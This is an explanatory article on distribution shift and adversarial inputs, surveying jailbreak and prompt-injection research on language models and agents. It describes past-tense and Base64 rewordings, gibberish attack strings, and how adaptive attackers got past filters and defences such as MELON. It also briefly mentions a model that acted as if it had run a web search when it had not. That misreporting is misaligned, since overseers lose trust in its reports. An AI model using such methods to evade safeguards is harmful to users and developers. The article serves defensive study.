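# Distribution shift from training inputs to adversarial inputs in production, including among competing AI agents

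## What is distribution shift, and what is special about an adversary's inputs?

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a machine learning system was trained on and the inputs it receives after deployment. It is a common reason that systems do well in testing but badly in use. The shift is usually unintended, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or customers change their habits. But sometimes an adversary chooses inputs because the system fails on them. Spammers do this to mail filters, and people who create malicious web pages do it to AI agents that read the web. Statisticians and computer security researchers have both studied this hostile case, but they describe it differently.

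### What a test score promises

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible input. For a mail filter, the inputs are messages, and a meeting reminder has a high probability while a message in Latin has a very low one. The training distribution, P, gives the probability of each input appearing in training, and the deployment distribution, Q, gives the probability of each input reaching the system in production. Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q.

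Developers normally keep some examples out of training and test the finished system on them. The score predicts later performance under an assumption that statisticians call "independent and identically distributed". *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains this as meaning that all the examples come from the same source and none of them depends on another. If a filter correctly sorts 98% of ten thousand messages that meet this assumption, it will probably sort about 98% of the next ten thousand from the same source correctly. The score doesn't predict how well the filter will sort messages from elsewhere. For instance, neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on unseen ones from the first.

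If x is an input and y is its correct answer, their joint probability factors in two ways: P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) names the ordinary kinds of shift after the factor that changes. The examples here come from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook D2L.

- **Covariate shift** changes which inputs arrive, P(x), but leaves the right answer to each one alone: a classifier of cats and dogs learns from photographs and then receives cartoons.
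- **Label shift** changes how common each answer is, P(y), but leaves the inputs that go with it alone: a disease spreads while its symptoms stay the same.
- **Concept shift** (or concept drift) changes the right answer itself, P(y | x): the usual name for a soft drink differs from one part of the United States to another.

No method can handle every possible shift. D2L points out that if the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped overnight while the pictures stayed the same, nothing in the pictures would reveal the change. Any guarantee about performance after a shift therefore depends on an assumption about how Q relates to P.

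### Three expected losses

Call the model f, and let ℓ(f, x) be the loss on input x, a number for how bad the model's answer is. To keep the notation short, assume that each input has one correct answer. The expected loss R is the average loss over all inputs, with each input weighted by its probability:

- under the training distribution, R(f, P) = Σ P(x) · ℓ(f, x);
- under a fixed deployment distribution, R(f, Q) = Σ Q(x) · ℓ(f, x);
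- under a deployment distribution that depends on the model, R(f, Q(f)) = Σ Q(f)(x) · ℓ(f, x), where Q(f)(x) is the probability of x when someone chooses inputs after seeing how f behaves.

A good test score is evidence that R(f, P) is low. If Q differs from P but stays fixed, a standard remedy for covariate shift is to weight each training example by Q(x)/P(x) and retrain, so that inputs more common in production than in training count for more. This requires a sample of production inputs, but not the correct answers to them. It fails for any input that can occur in production but not in training, because the weight is then infinite.

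Retraining has a further problem under Q(f), because the inputs can change in response to the new model, leaving it fitted to inputs that are out of date. This can happen even when nobody is hostile. D2L gives the hypothetical example of a lender whose model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender acts on this finding, applicants buy Oxfords, and footwear no longer predicts repayment.

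Average-case performance is averaged over a distribution such as P or a fixed Q. Worst-case performance is performance on the most damaging input an attacker can send, however improbable that input is under P. An attacker with enough time and knowledge raises R(f, Q(f)) to the worst case. Average-case and worst-case performance can differ greatly. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, cites an image classifier with one of the best defences of its day that correctly classified 74% of ordinary pictures and 43% of pictures an attacker had slightly altered.

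### The spam filter that spammers answer

The idea behind Q(f) goes back at least to work on spam filtering. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed that learning methods for changing data allow for change over time, but not for change that is "a function of the classifier itself". Spammers cause this second kind of change when they see which messages a filter blocks and rewrite their mail to get past it. The paper models this as a game in which each side knows the other's costs and gains.

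The filter in the game is naive Bayes, which was the standard choice at the time. It learns how much more often each word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up this evidence over a message, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The simulated spammer gains 20 units for each spam message that gets through and loses one unit for each word it adds. It adds the words that the filter associates most strongly with legitimate mail, and it leaves a message unchanged if disguising it would take more than 20 words.

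Dalvi and colleagues ran the game on mail from a linguistics list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam. When blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as admitting a spam, naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 unaltered spam messages. It missed all 481 once the spammer could add words, while a second filter, built with the spammer in mind, missed 93. For each incoming message, this filter estimates how likely a spammer would be to produce that exact text by disguising another spam with the least effort, and it adds that probability to the evidence. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the second filter missed 164 and naive Bayes missed 408.

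The recovery from 481 to 93 depends on the second filter moving last. The simulated spammer prepares for the ordinary filter, and the second filter is built using both that plan and the spammer's costs. The recovery might not hold against a spammer who then studied the second filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek also objected that it is unrealistic to assume the attacker knows the filter perfectly. But they showed, with real spam data, how an attacker can learn enough about a simple filter to construct attacks on it. The threat in the model therefore remains, since an attacker who lacks the knowledge can often acquire it.

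### An error of one in a million

Suppose that an AI agent shops for its user and reads messages from sellers. On ordinary messages, it accepts an inflated price once in a million messages, and each such error costs the user $100. Its expected loss under P is therefore a hundredth of a cent per message. In the holiday season, sellers write differently and the error rate rises tenfold, so the expected loss under this fixed Q is a tenth of a cent. Then one seller tries different messages until one makes the agent overpay, and sends that message from then on. The expected loss on that seller's messages is now $100 each, even though the agent has not changed and its test score was accurate.

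*A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) gives the arithmetic. If a model errs on a share r of ordinary inputs, an attacker who draws such inputs at random needs 1/r tries on average to find a mistake. For the shopping agent, that average is a million tries, and the chance of finding a mistake is about 63% within a million tries and 95% within three million. The attacker can then repeat the mistake, so the error rate over m inputs, including the search, is roughly (m − 1/r)/m. A seller who sends ten million messages gets an error rate of about 90%, and the rate approaches 100% as the messages continue. Goodfellow's example is an image classifier with a 2% error rate. The attacker finds a mistake to repeat after about 50 pictures, and the error rate over ten thousand pictures is 99.51%.

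Greater accuracy delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it. If an agent errs on one message in ten million instead of one in a million, the seller has to try ten times as many messages but still finds one that works.

The danger in this example depends on how easily and safely an attacker can search for mistakes. Goodfellow contrasts a guarded building, where each failed attempt to fool the face recognition system may end in arrest, with a detector of fake images, which an attacker can probe from anonymous accounts at no risk. A seller who can buy a copy of the shopping agent has an even greater advantage, because they can finish the search before sending the first real message. The search is harder when the seller needs a profitable mistake. If only one error in ten is profitable, the search takes ten times as long. Many models also choose their answers partly at random, so a message that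 worked once may fail the next time, and the seller has to look for the message that works most often.

Goodfellow emphasises the repetition, arguing that most research on attacks drops the assumption that inputs are identically distributed but still assumes they are independent. The seller breaks both assumptions, because every later message is a copy of an earlier success. If any error remains, a defence that only prepares the model for a different distribution still lets the seller find that error and repeat it.

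### Attacks on language models

A language model learns to continue text by training on a large body of it. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It becomes a language-model agent when it has access to tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment account and uses them to carry out a task over many steps.

Agents often face distribution shift that nobody intends. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to use tools in a simulated environment, then reworded the requests, renamed the tools and changed the format of the results. Performance fell under both of the usual training methods. Agents are more vulnerable to such shift than systems that answer one question at a time, because each step's result enters the record that every later step depends on, so misreading one result can cause errors throughout the rest of the task.

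Hostile inputs to language models fall into two groups, depending on whose wishes the attacker is working against. A jailbreak is an input a user gives a model to get it to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that an outsider hides in material an agent reads, to divert the agent from its user's task. The shopping agent's user might try a jailbreak to buy something the developer has ruled out, while a seller might place a prompt injection in a product description. Both are adversarial inputs, a term that covers any input someone chooses because it makes the system fail. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a similar definition, in which an input counts as adversarial because an adversary supplied it, even if it doesn't look odd.

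Developers look for such inputs by red-teaming, which means attacking their own systems, by hand or automatically, to find failures. They report an attack success rate, the share of attacks (or of attacked tasks) in which the attacker gets the intended result. This rate means little without the number of attempts, since the seller's rate is one in a million for a single random message but 95% for a search of three million messages.

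It also matters whether the attacker can respond to the defence. A static attack, such as one from a published collection of old jailbreaks, is written in advance and stays the same whatever system it targets. An adaptive attacker designs the attack around a particular defence, revises it after seeing the system's responses, or does both. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did both in *The Attacker Moves Second*, using automated search and a red-teaming competition with more than 500 participants. They broke most of the defences they tried, including many that had stopped nearly all static attacks. A static collection amounts to a fixed Q, so testing a defence against Q(f) requires adaptive attacks.

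### Is a jailbreak one more distribution shift?

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, Benjamin Plaut grants that the shift from training inputs to jailbreaks is unlike the natural kind, but calls it "a distribution shift nevertheless". He reasons that developers presumably would not release a system that misbehaved in training, so misbehaviour in use probably comes from a difference between the two settings. Training a model to refuse harmful requests protects the public only if the model also refuses jailbreaks.

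Some jailbreaks fit the description closely. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes jailbreaks that use kinds of text, such as requests in an unusual encoding, that appeared in the model's general training but hardly ever in its safety training. Other jailbreaks exploit a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, and a gap in the data is a less obvious explanation for these. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity* (2025) reports experiments in which jailbreaks transferred more readily from one model to another when the two represented text in similar ways. Training the first model on the second's answers to harmless prompts alone made the attacks transfer better. The paper locates the underlying flaw in those representations, which is compatible with a difference between P and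 Q but is evidence against the hope that wider safety training would be enough.

In cryptography, as Nasr and colleagues recall, a security claim covers every attacker who satisfies stated assumptions, such as a limit on computing power. In the notation above, this means that R(f, Q) stays below some bound for every Q that a permitted attacker could produce, so a good result on a single Q is not enough to establish the claim. Gilmer and colleagues explain why the order of moves is decisive. If the attacker first commits to a procedure that ignores the defender's model, that procedure defines a distribution, and the defender can collect samples from it and train on them. But if the procedure depends on the model, the defender has no fixed distribution to sample from.

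The security approach requires researchers to specify what the attacker can do. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. The assumed limits on the attacker must be realistic. A spammer must still deliver an advertisement, and someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture as long as viewers can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues complained that well over fifty papers on defending image classifiers assumed an attacker who could make only tiny changes to a randomly chosen picture. They found no compelling real example of an attacker restricted in this way. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over rather than make tiny changes to its appearance.

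Treating adversarial inputs as a distribution shift connects hostile failures to accidental ones and suggests a response. Plaut proposes that the system detect unfamiliar situations and then act cautiously or ask for help. This view also allows for the fact that most inputs are innocent, which a rule based only on the worst case ignores. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a classifier hardened against one type of attack lost some ordinary accuracy, and was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

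The shopping agent example doesn't fit neatly into the idea of distribution shift. The seller's message was an ordinary one, possible under P from the start, and only its frequency changed, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs might not flag it. Plaut's framework excludes errors that were present in training but too rare for anyone to notice. It also excludes harm that arises when several agents interact, even though each behaves safely on its own.

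## Why does training data leave out the inputs attackers find?

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples paired with refusals. They can't include every wording, so they rely on the model to refuse similar requests it hasn't seen. Attackers look for harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. Some of these are ordinary sentences that a larger or better-chosen set of examples would have included. Others work only because of quirks in one model, so nobody could have collected them before that model existed.

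### Ordinary wordings missing from the examples

Adversarial training means training a system on attacks so that it learns to resist them. In its standard form, the developer takes each training example, searches for the small change that makes the model do worst, and adjusts the model to do better on the changed version. Let x + δ be the example x after a change δ, and let Δ be the set of changes the search may make. The robust loss is the loss after the worst permitted change:

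ℓ_rob(f, x) = max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f, x + δ).

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, distinguish two averages of this loss:

- The **empirical robust risk** is the average over the n training examples: (1/n) Σ ℓ_rob(f, xᵢ).
- The **population robust risk** is the average over everything people naturally write: Σ N(x) · ℓ_rob(f, x), where N(x) is the probability of x in natural use.

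Developers minimise the empirical risk because they can compute it, but the population risk may stay high if the training examples leave gaps. Suppose people phrase harmful requests in ten equally common styles, and the training set contains eight of them. The loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a refusal. If the model refuses every request in those eight styles, along with every small variation, but answers every request in the other two, its empirical robust risk is zero and its population robust risk over harmful requests is 20%. A user who discovers one of the two missing styles succeeds every time. Searching harder for small changes around the training examples doesn't help much, because a search that starts from an English sentence is unlikely to reach the same sentence in Swahili.

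The past tense was one of these missing styles. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests and had a language model reword each one as a question about how people did such things in the past. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests, 57% after one rewording, and 88% when the attackers could make 20 attempts and count any success. GPT-4 judged these answers, and the 20-attempt figure was 65% and 73% under two other judging methods. Rewording requests in the future tense worked less well, at 61% by GPT-4's judgment. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not tell whether the safety data contained more requests about the future or the models treated questions about history as harmless.

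The gap between the two risks is clearest in the results for a model called R2D2. Its developers had used adversarial training against character strings that a computer had optimised to defeat refusals. Rewriting requests in the past tense still raised the attack success rate from 23% to 98% within 20 attempts.

Adding the missing style to the training data closed this gap. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on past-tense versions of 50 of the requests and tested it on the other 50. When these examples made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, the attack success rate fell from 74% to zero, but the model also refused 22% of harmless requests on similar topics, up from 3%. At 2%, it refused only 6% of the harmless requests, but the attack still succeeded 24% of the time.

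Gaps in training data also affect systems that don't handle language. Kaya's *Research Statement* describes malware detectors trained on the behaviour of programs in sandboxes, which are isolated test machines. The detectors caught 95% of malware in sandboxes but only 20% on users' machines. Retraining them on data from users' machines raised this to just 50%. Missing data therefore explains only part of the failure, and malware was also harder to recognise on real machines.

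### Abilities that spread further than refusals

A wording missing from safety training does harm mainly when the model can still understand it. Models often can, because their general training covers far more kinds of text than their safety training does. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this "mismatched generalization".

Their clearest example was Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters, digits and a few symbols. They gave encoded versions of 32 harmful requests to two OpenAI models. The smaller one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly failed to understand them. GPT-4 could read them, and it gave harmful answers to 34%, compared with 3% of the same requests in plain English. The more capable model was more vulnerable to Base64 but less vulnerable to some role-play attacks. A filter that can't read Base64 can't block a harmful request written in it, and Wei and colleagues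 concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Wei and colleagues had to infer this explanation from the models' behaviour, because the companies had not published their training data. More recent research on translation has examined the internals of open models. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three of them, with seven to nine billion parameters each, in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages that are common on the web, such as English and Japanese. They refused only 43.9% in "low-resource" languages, such as Khmer and Yoruba, which each make up less than 0.1% of a large collection of web pages.

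One explanation is that the models can't recognise harm in these languages. Aziz and colleagues tested this by recording the models' internal activity, a long list of numbers for each prompt. They subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, using only the common languages. The result is a direction in the space of internal activity, and a prompt's position along it gives a harmfulness score. Removing this direction from the models' activity sharply reduced refusals, which is good evidence that the models use it in refusing.

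In the low-resource languages, harmful prompts still tended to score higher than harmless ones, but lower than they did in English, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models refuse. On this account, the model detects the harm, but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal. Aziz and colleagues reset the threshold for each language with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, then used it to decide whether to strengthen or remove the harmfulness direction. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests widened from about 34 percentage points to 54.5.

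Two later papers suggest that detection itself is weaker than this. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) repeated the comparison with harmless prompts that are harder to distinguish from harmful ones. It measured the chance that a random harmful prompt outscores a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The harder prompts lowered this figure by less than 0.04 in common languages but by 0.20 to 0.42 in low-resource ones. The models may have been partly detecting suspicious topics instead of harmful intent. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and found that harmful prompts kept less than 10% of the English refusal signal in most combinations of language and model. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because a few dozen examples can correct a threshold, but a model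 that can't distinguish harmful from harmless requests in Twi needs much more training in Twi.

Attackers can exploit the conflict between following instructions and refusing, which Wei and colleagues call "competing objectives", even without gaps in the training data. For example, they can tell the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase that a refusal would rarely follow. This worked on 22% of the 32 requests to GPT-4, but on only 6% when the required opening was "Hello!"

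### Attacks that nobody thought to include

Someone usually has to think of a kind of attack before adding examples of it to the training data. The Microsoft article *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, by Huang, Payne and colleagues, proposes that this biases every stage of training towards attacks that work on people. A model first learns from text that records the tricks people play on each other. Human raters then teach it what counts as a threat by marking what looks threatening to them. Finally, human testers try the attacks they can imagine. A trick too absurd to fool a person would rarely appear at any stage.

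This is a hypothesis, because Huang and colleagues did not examine any training data. In their negotiation experiment, absurd arguments did lead some AI agents to accept losing deals. They also found that asking a language model to invent tactics didn't solve the problem, because the model suggested standard bargaining moves, such as opening with an extreme price, which are already well documented in the text that models learn from.

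Developers can instead take test inputs from real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut off conversations with earlier models after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. They used these replies to predict the new model's behaviour, then checked the predictions after its release. When the frequency of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had failed on them. The replays would also have revealed a fault nobody was testing for, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

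Real conversations are much better than invented prompts for estimating how often ordinary use goes wrong. They are less informative about attacks, because the users were writing to an older model and couldn't look for the new one's weaknesses. They also tend to miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

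### Failures too rare for tests to catch

Suppose a model fails on one query in a million. A developer who runs 10,000 independent tests has about a 99% chance of seeing no failures ((1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 0.99). If users then send 100 million queries from the same distribution, the expected number of failures is 100. Passing all 10,000 tests rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about three in 10,000, a rate that would produce about 30,000 failures in 100 million queries.

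Random variation in a model's answers hides further failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several small open models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness in its word choice, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. An innocent change to the wording of one request, about spreading xenophobia, raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%.

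These probabilities can help developers forecast failures they haven't seen. If two requests both produce refusals in a test, but one has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer and the other a one-in-a-billion chance, the 1% request is an early warning. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, built a forecasting method on this idea. They call the probability that a query x produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability, p(x), and convert it into a score:

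ψ(x) = −log(−log p(x)).

The score rises with p(x) and spreads out the very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Results from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggest that log S(ψ) is often close to a straight line for the highest scores:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a is negative.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, they set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve:

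ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a, which corresponds to the probability pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in a hundred has an elicitation probability above 0.001%, and one in a thousand has a probability above 0.1%. As queries become ten times rarer, −log p falls from 11.5 to 6.9, so it is multiplied by 0.6. On a straight line, it is multiplied by 0.6 again at every further tenfold step. It reaches 4.1 for one query in 10,000 and 2.5 for one in 100,000, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 1.6% and 8%. The developer should therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce a harmful answer about one time in twelve, compared with about one time in a thousand for the worst query in the test.

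Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using models from Anthropic, where most of them worked. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, whereas a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because this takes little compute, so the results are less certain for harmful answers in general.

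The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the test includes the kinds of query that will turn out worst. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried it on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They explain that a rare kind of prompt may be missing from the test but present in deployment. The forecast is then extrapolated only from common prompts and can't account for the rare ones. They also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases once deployment is large enough, so even a small difference between test and deployment can make a worst-case forecast badly wrong.

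### Attacks made for one model

Even if a developer could train on everything people naturally write and run as many tests as there will be queries, attackers could still succeed, because they don't have to write naturally and can use the finished model to guide their search. GCG, an automated method, repeatedly swaps pieces of text to make a harmful answer more likely, and often produces a string of gibberish. Such a string has a natural probability N(x) close to zero, so a model could fail on it every time and still have a population robust risk close to zero, provided that the small changes in Δ can't turn natural text into that string.

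Hu and colleagues call these inputs "model-specific" and natural ones, such as past-tense requests, "data-specific". Model-specific attacks usually don't work on many models, but data-specific attacks tend to, because developers train their models on much of the same text. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's comparison, gibberish strings optimised against the open model Vicuna succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. By the same judge, past-tense rewording succeeded on 65% of requests to GPT-4o. A developer who collects attacks on older models will therefore find many of the data-specific attacks that threaten a new model, but few of the model-specific ones, most of which don't exist until someone searches for them.

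Moving last helps even an attacker who uses only known attacks. When Wei and colleagues tried 28 of them on Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, the best one worked on 84% of 32 harmful requests. An attacker who could try all 28 on each request would have succeeded on every request. Current models resist attacks much better, but searching still helps. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an attack that adapted to the model's responses succeeded in 5.0% of attempts on Fable 5 and 8.5% on Opus 4.8. Fixed templates had lower success rates on both models.

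### Which of these problems would more data solve?

More data helps most with missing wordings and languages, once someone has identified the gap. But each correction tends to fix only the gap it targets. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, but it remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack. New abilities also create new gaps, so developers have to keep extending the safety data as their models improve. If inputs are missing because testers didn't think of them, more examples from the same testers will help little, and developers need data from other sources, such as real conversations.

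Catching rarer failures takes proportionally more test queries. Forecasting them from a smaller test reduces that number, but it assumes the test includes the worst kinds of query.

More data can't resolve the conflict between following instructions and refusing, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the aims of training rather than its examples. It also can't include attacks that depend on a model that doesn't exist yet. Even when the developer knows in advance which small changes an attacker may make, learning to resist them can take far more examples than learning to classify ordinary inputs. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple setting, whatever the training method, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in some simple settings, adding data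 at first widens the gap in error on ordinary inputs between models trained to resist attacks and standard models. Both results concern attackers limited to small changes, whereas someone attacking a language model can usually send any text.

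## How much worse do defences do against attackers who adapt?

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against adaptive attackers, who beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the 12 had let almost no attacks through in their developers' own tests. Recent models resist attacks better, but attackers still gain a lot from seeing why their earlier attempts failed. The experiments differ in their tasks, the number of attempts they allow and what counts as a success, so a system with a 10% attack success rate in one experiment may be weaker than one with 50% in another.

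### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The attackers that Nasr and colleagues used in October 2025 all worked in a loop. They proposed an attack, scored the response, kept the most promising attempts and revised them. There were four kinds:

- Gradient attacks, such as GCG, use the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model by rewarding it for getting closer to success.
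- Search asks a language model to improve on a sample of earlier attempts, while another model scores each result from 1 to 10.
- Human attackers competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence only with the attacks they expected to work best against it. They also gave the reinforcement-learning attacker a description of how each defence worked.

Three of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both aim to stop prompt injections, so they were tested in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles messages, files and travel bookings. A fixed attack template succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences. Search attacks succeeded in at least 95% of scenarios on three of the four models tested,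 but on GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, they succeeded in only 47% and 69% of scenarios against the two defences. The third defence, RPO, adds wording automatically optimised to prevent jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning attacks beat it 98% of the time, and gradient attacks 96%.

Defences that train the model on collected attacks did no better. Static prompt injections succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time in its developers' tests, but injections found by search succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded in every test against StruQ, which is also meant to stop prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers, which is meant to stop jailbreaks.

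Four of the defences are filters, separate models that screen text for attacks. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, attacks found by search got past three of the filters in at least 90% of scenarios and past the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%. The successful attacks often looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to block them would also block many harmless messages.

The last two defences rely on something the attacker doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of an injection. Attacks found by reinforcement learning got past it in every case. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the untrusted text probably caused it. An attacker using search, without knowing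 about the second run, beat MELON 76% of the time on the open model Llama 3.3. An attacker who knew about it wrote instructions that applied only in the first run, and succeeded 95% of the time.

The table gives the prompt-injection results for two of the models. Each search rate is the share of scenarios in which one search found a working attack within 800 queries.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search |
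|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed template never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who used only that template would have concluded that the undefended model was safe and that no defence could improve it. In the search results, changing the model often helped more than adding a defence. Gemini with any defence except PIGuard was easier to attack than GPT-5 Mini with none. But the PIGuard filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

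People did better than the automated search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the humans, since up to several hundred people worked on a scenario and the search ran once. But the best contestant who tried all 29 still succeeded in 75%. Most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model, but contestants still produced 69 working attacks. The contest's success rate can therefore be about 2% or 100%, depending on whether one counts submissions or scenarios.

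Nasr and colleagues left out one kind of defence, in which the agent decides on its plan before it reads any untrusted text and then sticks to it. Their attacks could not have succeeded against it in most of the scenarios, but it suits fewer kinds of task.

### Old tricks and new wordings

Developers have since improved their models' resistance to well-known attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

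| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static obfuscation, such as codes and stock role play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

In the tree search, an attacking model writes several versions of a request, drops the weak ones and builds on the rest for up to three steps. The search and persuasion rates are shares of requests, with one search or one rewording per request. The obfuscation rate is a share of attempts, with six disguises per request. This difference in counting doesn't explain the gap, because obfuscation produced 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8, and even if each came from a different request, it worked on only 1% of requests.

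The persuasive rewording is also static in that it doesn't use the model's responses. Like the past-tense requests, it could still work well, and it did almost as well as tree search against Fable 5.1. The rate for codes and stock role play is probably low because developers have known about them for a long time.

Fable 5.1 is newer than Fable 5 but resisted attacks less well. The two attacks that all three models faced succeeded 5.8% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.7% against Fable 5 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 whether Franco required one judge's vote or all five to count an attack as successful. However, the attacking model changed between the two rounds of testing, from Qwen3-32B to the newer Qwen3.8-27B, both with their safety training removed. A stronger attacker could account for part of the difference.

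Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates fairly evenly, but the rate for persuasion rose far more than for tree search, and tree-search success on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. This is reasonable evidence that the models themselves differ, but it is not conclusive, because better writing might matter most when the attacker has only one try. Retesting Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco has not done so. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, describes mixed results on the company's own harmlessness tests compared with the previous version.

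Part of Fable 5's advantage came from not answering. It responded to 56% of the attacks, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among the attacks that received a response, tree search succeeded at similar rates on all three models (10.1% on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1). The persuasion rates still differed widely, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% respectively. For a developer concerned only with preventing harmful answers, no response works as well as a refusal. But if the developer later makes the model respond more often, much of its apparent resistance to tree search may disappear.

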